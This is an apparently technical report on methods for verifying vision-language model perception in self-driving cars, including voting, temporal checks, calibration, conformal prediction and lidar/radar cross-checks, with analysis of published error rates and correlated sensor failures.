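With LLaVA's recall on full Waymo images (p = 0.393), a majority vote of three answers finds 34 per cent of pedestrians, fewer than a single answer does. The any-of-three rule, which accepts a single "yes", finds 78 per cent, but it also invents more pedestrians. By the same formulas, a model that wrongly answers "yes" for 10 per cent of images without pedestrians would do so for 27 per cent of them under the any-of-three rule and about 3 per cent under the majority rule.

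LLaVA's results on the image regions follow the majority formula closely. Best-of-three lowered its recall from 38.3 to 32.8 per cent on Waymo, exactly as the formula predicts, and from 34.2 to 29.0 per cent on PREPER CITY. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues conclude that the method does not work for models that often miss people.

They also published how often the three answers agreed, which lets readers calculate how other voting rules would have performed. One count for LLaVA appears to be a misprint (220, where only 589 fits the total), but it affects only the single-answer figure for empty regions.

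| A region counts as containing a pedestrian if | GPT-4V, occupied regions | GPT-4V, empty regions | LLaVA, occupied regions | LLaVA, empty regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer is "yes" | 95.9% | 17.9% | 36.5% | 34.4% |
| At least two of three are "yes" | 96.3% | 15.1% | 31.1% | 29.1% |
| At least one of three is "yes" | 97.7% | 30.3% | 72.1% | 70.0% |
| All three are "yes" | 93.9% | 8.3% | 6.3% | 4.2% |

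LLaVA answered "yes" almost as often for empty regions as for occupied ones. Under the any-of-three rule, it would have found 72 per cent of the pedestrians but also reported a pedestrian in 70 per cent of the empty regions. No voting rule can fix this, because the answers contained hardly any information about whether someone was there.

Voting did help GPT-4V a little. Its recall barely changed, and its precision, calculated from the published F1 scores, rose from 61 to 65 per cent on Waymo and from 65 to 70 per cent on PREPER CITY. Requiring three "yes" answers would have more than halved its false reports, which makes it an option for developers who can tolerate some extra misses.

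### When the answers are not independent

GPT-4V's recall on the PREPER CITY regions was 92.5 per cent for a single answer. A majority vote over three answers would have raised it to 98.4 per cent if their errors were independent, but the vote reached only 93.6 per cent.

Asking GPT-4V again could not correct nearly half of its wrong answers, counting both misses and false reports, because they concerned regions that it got wrong all three times. Across both datasets, it missed a pedestrian in about 4 per cent of its answers. If those misses had been independent, the expected number of regions missed all three times would have been 0.03 out of the 427 occupied regions, but the actual number was ten. GPT-4V also invented a pedestrian all three times in 119 empty regions, compared with about eight expected if the errors had been independent.

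Statisticians express this as an effective number of votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the formula

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of votes and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. For GPT-4V's answers about occupied regions, ρ works out at about 0.68, so three votes were worth 1.3 independent ones. A hundred votes would be worth about 1.5. LLaVA's ρ was only about 0.05, so its votes were almost independent, and useless for the reason given above. Repetition can remove random errors, but more than half of GPT-4V's misses were in regions where it missed the pedestrian every time.

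Changing the question slightly between votes can expose answers that only look stable. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, gave a range of models multiple-choice questions about driving scenes and shuffled the answer options each time. GPT-4o answered 76.2 per cent of the questions correctly in a single trial, but only 66.1 per cent correctly in every trial. For LLaVA-1.5 with seven billion parameters, the figures were 55.1 and 33.8 per cent. A vote with shuffled options would reveal some of the answers that depend on the order of the options, which are a poor basis for a driving decision.

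The more obvious remedy is to use a different model for each of the three votes. Tan and colleagues' results, described earlier, are encouraging, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. A Llama vision model and a related text-only model did so on 97 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when different companies had built them. The questions were not about traffic, so a carmaker would have to measure the overlap on street images. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always identical, so for these questions the carmaker would need to measure how often the models are wrong on the same image.

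### Using earlier frames

A pedestrian who was in view a moment ago is probably still there. In the 2024 study's human-checked labels, 5.4 per cent of the regions without a pedestrian had contained one in both of the previous two frames. The share was 15.5 per cent for regions that GPT-4V labelled empty and 27.5 per cent for those that LLaVA labelled empty. These higher shares suggest that the models were missing pedestrians who were still there.

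Mahawatta Dona and colleagues turned this into two rules. THV, short for "two historical votes", labels a region by majority, using the answers for earlier frames. The paper doesn't make clear whether the current frame's answer also counts, but the recall of the random answers fits a majority over all three frames much better than a vote of the two earlier ones. THV-2 changes the current frame's answer from "no" to "yes" if the model found a pedestrian in both earlier frames, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

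| | Recall, Waymo | F1, Waymo | Recall, PREPER CITY | F1, PREPER CITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, single answer | 98.6% | 75.3% | 92.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4V, best-of-three | 98.3% | 78.1% | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4V, THV | 87.9% | 68.1% | 79.5% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4V, THV-2 | 94.1% | 64.2% | 86.5% | 63.0% |
| LLaVA, single answer | 38.3% | 29.8% | 34.2% | 27.8% |
| LLaVA, best-of-three | 32.8% | 27.8% | 29.0% | 26.2% |
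| LLaVA, THV | 33.1% | 26.9% | 21.1% | 18.8% |
| LLaVA, THV-2 | 49.8% | 32.4% | 38.9% | 27.6% |
| Random, single answer | 45.6% | 29.3% | 47.5% | 29.5% |
| Random, best-of-three | 40.3% | 26.0% | 50.0% | 31.3% |
| Random, THV | 41.4% | 26.0% | 39.5% | 25.8% |
| Random, THV-2 | 59.4% | 32.1% | 58.9% | 32.8% |

Both rules made GPT-4V worse, and the paper recommends against them for that model. It calls THV-2 promising for LLaVA, whose recall rose by 17 points on Waymo and 10 on PREPER CITY compared with best-of-three. But the same rule raised the recall of random answers by 19 and 9 points. THV-2 produces more "yes" answers whatever their source, so recall can be expected to rise even if the earlier frames add no useful information.

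GPT-4V's THV-2 figures are also odd. As described, THV-2 only changes "no" to "yes", so it cannot lower recall on the same set of answers, yet recall fell by 4.5 points on Waymo and 6 on PREPER CITY. Perhaps the team scored a different set of frames, or the program did not do what the paper describes. Until someone explains the drop, the table is weak evidence against THV-2 as an idea.

The third method checks whether a pedestrian's movement is physically plausible, since one who seems to jump across the street between frames is probably invented. The team divided each frame into 15 regions and, whenever GPT-4V reported a pedestrian, looked for one in the same or a neighbouring region in the two previous frames. On selected sequences from both datasets, recall was 96.4 per cent, accuracy 85.9 per cent and F1 49.5 per cent. The team describes the results as very promising because so few pedestrians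 were missed.

The F1 score implies a precision of 33 per cent, so two out of three reported pedestrians were not there, even after a check meant to remove them. The three figures imply that only about 7 per cent of the regions contained anyone, so a program that always answered "no" would have been about 93 per cent accurate. The paper gives no result for the same regions without the check, so readers can't tell how many invented pedestrians the check removed.

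Ordinary software should do the counting across frames. *What's the Catch?* (2026) swapped two consecutive frames in short image sequences and asked VLMs whether anything was out of order. The models generally performed near chance, although they reliably noticed when a frame was replaced with random noise. A model that cannot detect swapped frames is unlikely to notice that a cyclist has vanished for one frame.

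### A child steps out from behind a van

Suppose a child steps into the road from behind a parked van. The model correctly reports a pedestrian in the first frame that shows her, but the two earlier frames showed only the van.

THV deletes her because two of the three votes are "no". She appears on the list one frame later, if the model finds her again. The study used every tenth frame of the Waymo recording. If a camera takes ten images a second, the next sampled frame comes a second later, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time. Using every frame would cut that distance to 1.4 metres, but few VLMs can process ten images a second, and images taken a tenth of a second apart are so alike that the model may repeat its errors from one to the next.

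THV-2 keeps the child on the list because it never changes a "yes". If the model misses her in the first frame, though, the rule cannot restore her, because there is no earlier sighting. The plausibility check would discard her because it cannot distinguish a real child who emerges in the middle of the image from an invented one.

In the study's own data, about 15 per cent of the regions that contained a pedestrian had shown none in either of the two previous frames. Many of these people had presumably just walked in from the next region. The plausibility check allows for such movement, but THV would reject these detections even if the model answered every question correctly. GPT-4V's recall under THV, 88 and 79 per cent, is close to the limit this sets.

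A safer design would let earlier frames add objects to the list but not remove them. Software could also treat the edge of a parked van like the edge of the image, as a place where people may appear without warning. That requires the van's location, which a yes-or-no answer does not provide.

### Token probability and calibration

Confidence needs no history, so a child in her first frame gets the same treatment as anyone else. When a model generates text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Asked whether there is a pedestrian, it might give "yes" 0.7 and "no" 0.3. Entropy summarises how spread out these probabilities are:

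H = −Σ p log₂ p

For probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy is 0.88 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for an even split. For 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.08 bits. Software could accept answers with low entropy and slow the car down for the rest.

Token probabilities are harder to use as confidence scores when the model describes a scene freely. The model may split its probability between "pedestrian", "person" and "woman", so each word scores low even though the combined probability that someone is there is high. An object the model never mentions has no token and therefore no score, so software has to ask specifically about cyclists to get a score for one the model missed.

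A confidence score can be judged on calibration and discrimination. It is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that, for example, 80 per cent of answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right. Researchers measure this with the expected calibration error, which they calculate by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A score discriminates if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50 per cent. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is also 50 per cent, so its score cannot help separate right answers from wrong ones.

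Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* that language models tend to be overconfident, particularly after training on human feedback, which limits how well their probabilities indicate errors. The paper's method instead measures conflict between features inside the model. It improved average AUROC by 4 to 10 per cent on three models, though not on a driving task.

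A developer can also prompt the model to state its confidence. *VL-Calibration* (2026) argues that a single score mixes how well the model made out the image with how sound its reasoning was, and that expectations learned from text can hide poor vision. It therefore trains the model to score each separately. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested whether such scores depend on what the model has just written about the image. Changing parts of that text hardly changed Qwen3-VL-8B's visual confidence in 64 to 73 per cent of cases, and in 70 to 79 per cent after VL-Calibration's training. The stated confidence therefore seems to depend little on the observations it is supposed to rate.

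### Confidence under glare, fog, blur and a dirty lens

Mammen and colleagues tested the confidence of five recent models on driving questions. They asked the same questions about clean images and about versions with artificial glare, fog, motion blur or patches of lens occlusion. Their uncertainty score combines entropy with a measure of how much the answer depends on the parts of the image that the model attends to most. This score should do better than entropy alone when a model relies on patterns from its training instead of the image.

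The table shows results for 1,117 questions from NuScenes-QA-mini, which cover the existence, number, type and status of objects. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, glare | AUROC, clean | AUROC, glare | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 | 29.5 | 67.0 | 60.0 | 49.5 | 63.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 | 37.2 | 64.7 | 52.1 | 29.5 | 40.4 |
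| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 | 29.8 | 63.5 | 55.1 | 54.7 | 63.3 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 | 36.4 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 50.0 | 45.1 | 51.7 | 55.2 | 19.1 | 21.9 |

Even the confidence score with the best AUROC on clean images, 67.0, would be a weak check. If the scores of right and wrong answers both followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of right answers would catch only about a quarter of the wrong ones. Alpamayo 1.5, the only one of the five models built for driving, had the highest accuracy and the lowest calibration error on clean images, but its score barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

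Alpamayo's AUROC rose under all four conditions, by between 0.6 points in fog and 8.8 points with lens occlusion. Glare lowered the AUROC of the other four models by 7 to 13 points, while fog, blur and lens occlusion hurt them less. Qwen's calibration figures are the most worrying. If Qwen was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 92 per cent on clean images and 93 per cent under glare, while its accuracy fell from 42 to 30 per cent.

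The confidence scores did no better on the other large question sets. On questions from French driving-theory tests, AUROC on clean images ranged from 49.0 to 56.6. On questions about distances and directions, LLaVA-OneVision's AUROC was 33.6, so its wrong answers usually had higher confidence scores than its right ones. Mammen and colleagues found no model that did well on accuracy, calibration and AUROC together.

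### Conformal prediction

A developer does not need calibrated scores to set a threshold with a known error rate. Conformal prediction derives the threshold from labelled examples, whatever the quality of the model. To limit missed pedestrians to a share α, it works like this:

1. Collect n images that contain a pedestrian and run the model on each.
2. Give each image the score r = 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigned to "pedestrian". A high score means the model nearly missed her.
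3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. On the road, report a possible pedestrian whenever 1 − p ≤ q.

With 99 images and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the car has to react whenever the model gives "pedestrian" a probability of at least 0.15. The method misses at most 10 per cent of pedestrians on average.

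The proof assumes only that the new image and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls within the lowest 90 is at least 90 per cent. The guarantee does not apply to any particular junction. It also needs much more labelled data when errors must be rare, since limiting misses to one in 10,000 takes at least 9,999 labelled pedestrians. With fewer, the method can meet that limit only by reporting a pedestrian in every image.

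*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this to a VLM in the CARLA driving simulator. The model receives a camera image with the planned path drawn on it and judges whether the path is safe. A path counts as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds causes a collision. The researchers aimed to miss at most 10 per cent of unsafe paths and gave more weight to calibration scenes that resembled the current one.

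| | Unsafe paths flagged | Safe paths flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, own verdict | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, conformal | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, own verdict | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, conformal | 88.4% | 44.5% |

The method nearly reached its target, but it flagged about half of all safe paths. Conformal prediction can set the right threshold without improving the model's ability to tell safe paths from unsafe ones. The score used in the table comes from a small classifier that the team trained on Qwen's internal signals. When the method used the model's token probabilities instead, it flagged 99.2 per cent of the unsafe paths and 95.6 per cent of the safe ones.

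Marques and colleagues acknowledge that their data break the assumption of exchangeability. The 40,455 frames came from 90 simulated drives, and neighbouring frames of one drive are nearly the same image. The test scenarios also differed from those used for calibration. The results still came close to 90 per cent, which is encouraging, but the guarantee does not cover this result, which was observed only in these scenarios.

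Weather breaks the assumption too. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, used a related method, conformal risk control, on YOLOv8x, a conventional camera detector. It picks the highest score threshold τ for which

n/(n + 1) × R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R(τ) is the average share of objects missed in n calibration images. With a budget of 20 per cent, a threshold set on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night. Separate thresholds for night scenes restored the budget, at a cost of 43 to 117 false alarms per image. In daytime fog, rain, sand and snow, separate thresholds worked with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. The car would have to know which threshold to use, however, and the camera-based weather estimators that the researchers tried could not single out fog.

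Those false alarms do not violate the guarantee, which covers only missed objects. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025), the method that Taylor and colleagues build on, includes a photograph in which the detector labels the moon as a kite, a mistake the method does not penalise. Taylor and colleagues therefore propose that a developer first decide how many false alarms, λ, are worth accepting to avoid one miss. The software keeps a detection if its estimated probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ), so with λ = 10 it keeps anything above 9.1 per cent. This rule also depends on calibration. In real fog, 17 per cent of the detections near that cut-off were real objects, so the software was discarding some that it should have kept.

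A system could also decline to answer when its confidence is low. *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (2025) trains a policy that adjusts the conformal thresholds for abstaining, and reports higher accuracy and better detection of hallucinations on general questions about text and images. In a car, declining to answer would trigger the fallback, so each abstention would have the same downside as a flag.

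Lowering the confidence threshold also cannot recover an object that the detector never found, because an object without a detection has no score. In Taylor and colleagues' data, the detector never found 11 to 18 per cent of the objects, even when the software accepted every detection with a score of at least 0.001.

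## Checking against other sensors and detectors

A pedestrian that a camera model misses may still reflect a lidar pulse. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues favour language-model judges for checks inside the vehicle because they need no ground truth. Comparing the VLM's output with lidar, radar, a conventional detector or a map also needs no ground truth, and it adds information about the street that rereading the same captions cannot. To make the comparison, the software must first work out which object each of the VLM's words refers to.

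### Matching words to objects

Suppose the VLM outputs "A woman is stepping out from behind a van on the right, and the light is green." The tracker lists a van 30 metres ahead, a cyclist beside it and a small unlabelled cluster of lidar points at the van's rear corner. A matching program could work like this:

1. Split the sentence into entries and translate each noun into one of the tracker's classes, so that "woman" becomes "pedestrian".
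2. Turn "on the right" into a range of directions.
3. Look up the tracks in that range at the moment the camera took the image.
4. Pair each entry with at most one track, choosing the pairs that fit best in class and position.
5. Sort the results into objects that both sources report, objects that only the VLM reports and objects that only the other sensors report.

The main weakness of this check is the VLM's directions. If the camera covers 60 degrees and the VLM gives an object's position only as a quarter of the image, that quarter is about 8 metres wide at a distance of 30 metres. The van, the cyclist and the pedestrian could all fit inside it, so the program may pair "woman" with the cyclist. A developer can ask the VLM for a box around each object instead, but the box may be in the wrong place.

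Delay causes errors too. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second covers 2.5 metres in half a second and 30 metres in six seconds. If the program compared a six-second-old answer with the current tracks, it would count one correctly described cyclist as both an invented object and a missed one. Misaligned sensors have a similar effect, since a camera turned by one degree shifts everything 50 metres away by almost a metre. Vibration and heat can cause such drift, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of faults in cameras, lidar and radar.

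### What each outcome can mean

| Outcome | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Both report the object | It is there; both are wrong; or the program has paired two different things |
| Only the VLM reports it | The VLM invented it; the other sensors cannot detect it; or a detector found it and discarded it |
| Only the other sensors report it | The VLM missed it; a sensor produced a false echo; or the object does not matter for driving |

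Lidar can detect an object where the VLM reports one without the VLM having identified it correctly. If the VLM mistakes the woman on a bus-shelter poster for a pedestrian, lidar will detect the shelter in the same place, and a program that compares only positions would confirm the invented pedestrian. To catch the error, the program would also have to compare size and shape, and reject a lidar cluster three metres wide as too wide to be a person.

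Checking each part of a VLM's report separately is a better rule than a veto, under which the planner ignores any object that no other sensor confirms. When a VLM reports a burning vehicle, for example, lidar can confirm that a vehicle-sized object is there, and only the fire depends on the VLM alone. A veto would remove many invented objects, but also the rare real ones that developers install a VLM to find.

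A detector may also have weak evidence that it would normally throw away. The half-hidden pedestrian in the first example of this report got a score of 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5. If that score is a well-calibrated probability, Bayes' rule shows how much the VLM's "yes" should change it:

odds after = odds before × (rate of "yes" when someone is there / rate of "yes" when nobody is)

In the Gothenburg pedestrian study, GPT-4V answered "yes" for 95.9 per cent of the occupied image regions and 17.9 per cent of the empty ones, a ratio of 5.4. Its "yes" would raise the probability that a pedestrian is present from 0.41 to 0.79, and the pedestrian would go on the list. LLaVA's rates were 36.5 and 34.4 per cent, so its "yes" would raise the probability only to 0.42. The weight a VLM's report deserves depends on its error rates, so a developer has to measure them before giving the report any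 weight.

The same formula is dangerous when the VLM reports no object. If GPT-4V answered "no", the probability would fall from 0.41 to about 0.03. The formula assumes that the VLM and the detector err independently, but a pedestrian who is mostly hidden from the detector is mostly hidden from the VLM too. Using the VLM to add doubtful objects is therefore safer than using it to delete them.

Most objects that only the other sensors report are harmless. A VLM has no reason to mention every parked car and lamp post, so a program that flagged each omission would raise alarms constantly. It should flag only objects that the car could hit. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) counted an object as a collision risk if it and the car could reach the same place within the time the car needs to stop. In the 16 Waymo scenes the paper analysed, 7,565 of about 93,000 labelled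 objects, or 8 per cent, met this definition.

Errors in the other sensor cause some of the remaining disagreements. Radar waves can bounce off a wall or barrier before they return, which produces a "ghost" target where there is nothing. Dust, smoke, fog and rain can send lidar pulses back early. A car that braked for every such echo would brake needlessly, a problem that regulators have investigated in conventional systems.

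### Is something solid in the way?

The simplest cross-sensor check locates obstacles without identifying them. Bansal and colleagues reviewed four fatal crashes for which investigators had published reports. In each, the driving software failed to detect or disregarded an obstacle: a truck in two crashes, a crash attenuator (a crushable barrier that protects cars from a concrete one) in another, and the pedestrian in Tempe. They argue that a car can avoid a collision without knowing which of these is ahead. A path that avoids all occupied space also avoids every object in it, so the software needs only the distance to the nearest edge of an obstacle and the stretch of road that the obstacle blocks.

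This reduced task suits a short geometric program. Engineers can work out such a program's behaviour on paper, which they cannot yet do for a large neural network. Bansal and colleagues analysed an existing program, Depth Clustering. A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each tilted at a different angle. For each direction, the program works upward from the lowest beam, calculating the slope between each point and the next. On a flat road, the slope is close to zero. If it changes by more than 10 degrees, the program marks an obstacle.

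A program can detect an obstacle from the slope between neighbouring lidar points, without identifying the object. For example, a child might stand 30 metres from a lidar mounted 2.2 metres above the road, with beams about a third of a degree apart. One beam hits the road at 28.5 metres. The next hits the child's shoe, 5 centimetres above the ground. The slope between these two points is only 2 degrees, too small to indicate an obstacle. The third beam hits her leg at the same distance as the shoe, but 22 centimetres above the ground. The slope between the shoe and the leg is 90 degrees, so the program marks an obstacle.

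The proof that this works depends on several conditions:

- The pulses must return. Very absorbent, transparent or mirror-like surfaces may prevent this, as may particles in the air.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it. For Waymo's lidar, this means about 17 centimetres at 75 metres.
- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. Waymo's top lidar first reaches the road 6.7 metres away, so closer obstacles need a second, lower lidar.
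- The obstacle must be tall enough for its distance. Within Waymo's 75-metre range, the required height was always below half a metre.

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, turned this analysis into a safeguard. Ordinary driving software, here Baidu's Apollo 5.0, controls the car. A separate safety layer compares the software's list of objects with the obstacles that Depth Clustering finds. If an obstacle is missing from the list and the car could hit it, the safety layer brakes. The top speed at which this is certain to prevent a collision with a stationary obstacle is

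v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where a is the car's braking deceleration, L is the delay before it brakes and D is the distance at which the lidar is sure to detect the obstacle, minus a safety margin. With a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle 0.75 metres tall, such as the back of a saloon car, the limit in the simulated set-up was 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. Solving the formula for D gives 21 metres. The simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres, but its 32 beams were too far apart to guarantee detection of such a low obstacle any further away.

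The assumed delay is optimistic, because the slowest times the paper reports for the two parts of the safety layer add up to 0.048 seconds. Using that total in the formula lowers the limit by only about 1 km/h, so the result still holds, although time spent waiting for the next lidar scan would lower the limit further.

### How well the geometric check performed

An automatic comparison found that Depth Clustering had detected 7,402 of the 7,565 Waymo obstacles that posed a collision risk. Bansal and colleagues inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that none had been missed. They attributed 153 to labels that were too large or in the wrong place and 10 to a single vehicle that Depth Clustering had split into two boxes over several frames.

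Zero misses in 7,565 obstacles would normally mean a true miss rate below about 0.04 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The evidence is weaker than that because many of the obstacles are the same vehicle in successive frames, and all 16 scenes had clear weather. The researchers who developed the analysis also decided which apparent misses were real. Their explanations are plausible, since lidar points show where a label is wrong, but an independent inspection would have been more convincing.

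In the simulation, the team placed a stationary vehicle in the car's path and deleted it from Apollo's object list. They varied the starting speed from 5 to 40 m/s and the distance from 10 to 100 metres, and ran 2,400 simulations, including comparison runs. Below the speed limit, the safety layer prevented every collision that braking could have prevented, as did a car that braked fully from the start. Above the limit, the safety layer had more collisions than the car that braked at once.

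The proof applies only to obstacles that are standing still or moving away, and that the lidar can detect early enough. It does not cover a child who steps out ten metres ahead, though braking would still reduce the speed of the impact. The safety layer also does not correct a bad decision about an obstacle that the main software has found. If Apollo's list already includes a deer, the safety layer stops braking, even if the car then hits the deer.

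A larger gap is that Bansal and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. In one run with an obstacle in the neighbouring lane, the car braked slightly more often than it did under Apollo alone, and they describe the effect on its speed as minimal. That run started at walking pace, so it is weak evidence of how the car would behave on a motorway in the rain. The mathematical analysis covers missed obstacles but leaves out the parts of Depth Clustering that suppress false ones, so a carmaker would have to measure false alarms on the road.

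These experiments also used a conventional detector, whose boxes are easy to compare with obstacles detected by lidar. A VLM that only describes the scene doesn't give positions, so the matching program has to supply them. With a VLA, it is easier to ignore the text and test whether the planned path runs through an obstacle.

### What geometry cannot confirm

If a VLM reports a red traffic light as green, lidar and radar cannot detect the error, because the light has the same shape either way. Lidar can locate a police officer in a junction, but points on an outstretched arm are a poor basis for deciding whether she is stopping the traffic or waving it on. It can find the metal plate of a sign but does not read the words. Oil or a painted arrow on the road has no height, so the geometric check treats it as road. Bansal and colleagues deliberately leave out object classes and sign information,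 because a vehicle does not need them to avoid hitting something solid.

Other sources fill some of these gaps. A detector trained only on traffic lights can give a second reading of the colour, although it uses the same kind of image. A detailed map of permanent lights would help with traffic lights carried as cargo on a truck, since the map shows no light there and the tracker measures the "light" moving at 80 km/h. But maps go out of date, particularly around roadworks, where real temporary lights may be missing from the map and a worker's hand signals may overrule them.

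Cross-sensor checks are most useful for determining whether an object is present, which a conventional detector can usually do well already. They are least useful for checking what something means, such as a gesture or an unusual sign, because the only other source available may be another camera model.

### When two channels miss the same pedestrian

Engineers use "channel" to mean a sensor together with the software that interprets it. Two channels are independent if a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by the other. The chance that both miss is then the product of their miss rates.

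Suppose a VLM misses 20 per cent of pedestrians and a lidar channel misses 2 per cent. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.4 per cent of pedestrians, or one in 250. If the VLM also misses every pedestrian that lidar misses, the joint rate is 2 per cent, which is five times as high and the maximum possible given lidar's own miss rate.

Suppose the VLM misses 20 per cent of pedestrians, and lidar misses 2 per cent of those the VLM finds but 30 per cent of those it misses, because small, distant and half-hidden people are difficult for both. Both systems then miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 per cent of pedestrians, and lidar's overall miss rate is 7.6 per cent. An engineer who tested lidar only on the easy cases and assumed that the two systems fail independently would calculate a joint miss rate of 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.4 per cent, which is fifteen times too low. To calculate the joint rate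 correctly, engineers need the safeguard's miss rate on objects the VLM has missed, rather than its miss rate on ordinary test data.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, set out the general formula. If the channels have miss rates p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the joint miss rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

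For error rates of 20 and 2 per cent, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the joint rate from 0.4 to about 1 per cent. Correlation matters more when errors are rarer, because the product p₁p₂ shrinks faster than the correlation term.

Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that showing directly that a camera system is safer than a human driver would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Using two independent channels would reduce that to about 52 million, because each channel would have to meet a much looser target. If the channels' errors had a correlation of just 0.01, the figure would rise to about 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough takes roughly as many images as testing the whole system directly, so a carmaker cannot avoid the testing by measuring independence instead.

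Gottschalk and colleagues also measured correlations between pairs of small neural networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. When both networks trained on the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate images lowered this to about 0.58 and 0.66, while using a different network design made almost no difference. The researchers also showed the networks a three-dimensional digit from different directions, as a stand-in for different sensors. This lowered the correlation more, but not enough to deliver the full saving in test data. They caution that their results do not directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ far more than two views of a digit. The experiments do show that having different teams train two networks does not by itself make their errors independent.

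A detector trained on a VLM's labels can inherit the VLM's systematic errors. If it does, comparing the two will not reveal those errors, because both make them.

### Rain, darkness and occlusion

Channels that share no components can still fail together because the same weather affects them all. For example, two channels might each miss 2 per cent of pedestrians in clear air and 30 per cent in fog, with fog on 5 per cent of drives and their misses independent within each kind of weather. Each channel then misses 3.4 per cent of pedestrians overall. If their misses were also independent overall, both would miss the same pedestrian about 0.12 per cent of the time. They actually do so 0.49 per cent of the time, about four times as often, and more than nine tenths of these joint misses happen in fog.

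For this reason, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) calls for an explicit analysis of whether sensor errors are independent. It describes a binomial model of redundant sensors, which treats errors as independent, and a beta-binomial model, which lets them cluster, as in the fog example.

How much two channels share depends on the condition. The table draws on the review by Possenti and colleagues, except for the last row, which follows from the geometry of the scene.

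| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Badly affected | Supplies its own light | Hardly affected |
| Glare | Badly affected | Different weaknesses | Hardly affected |
| Rain and fog | Affected | Affected, because droplets weaken and scatter the pulses | Mostly resilient |
| Water or dirt on the sensor | Affected | Affected | Affected |
| A van hiding a pedestrian | Blocked | Blocked | Usually blocked |

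Lidar is therefore a good check on a VLM at night but a worse one in fog. Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb is that haze cuts lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In their simulated car, haze would lower the safe speed from 64 to about 44 km/h. Dense fog would reduce the range to one metre, but the lowest beam first reaches the road at 3.9 metres, so the conditions for the proof would not hold at any speed.

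Occlusion is the hardest case, because adding a sensor on the same roof barely changes the view. If a van completely hides a child, the camera and the lidar will both miss the child, so comparing their outputs will not reveal the error. A sensor on the front bumper may see past the van slightly earlier.

A conventional detector that uses the same camera as the VLM shares even more of the VLM's weaknesses. Xie and colleagues tested two camera-based 3D detectors on images with six kinds of degradation, including darkness, fog, snow and motion blur. Mean average precision, a standard score from 0 to 100 for how well a detector finds and places objects, fell from 34.9 to 19.3 for one detector and from 41.6 to 20.1 for the other. A VLM's descriptions, though fluent, are also least trustworthy in these conditions.

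They also tried the reverse arrangement, in which a VLM helps the detector. The VLM identified what was wrong with the image and selected a matching program to restore it. The scores recovered to 22.7 and 25.1, but both detectors still performed far worse than on clean images.

There is little evidence on joint failures in traffic. Possenti and colleagues found that earlier studies mostly examine one sensor at a time and pay little attention to faults that occur together. They provide a taxonomy and a free toolkit with 94 programs that add faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data. A carmaker could use the toolkit to measure how often a VLM and its checking channel miss the same pedestrian, although artificial fog only approximates real fog. They also point out that combining sensors can hide a fault without revealing which sensor has it. A car may then drive for weeks with only one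 working channel while its engineers assume that both work.

### Separate channels or cameras alone

Most systems with several sensors merge their data into one list of objects. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that this provides redundancy without independence. If the software needs cameras, radar and lidar together to build an accurate list, mud on the front camera or a large metal plate that disrupts the radar can spoil the whole list. The paper proposes separate channels that can each drive the car safely alone, for example one based on cameras and one on radar and lidar.

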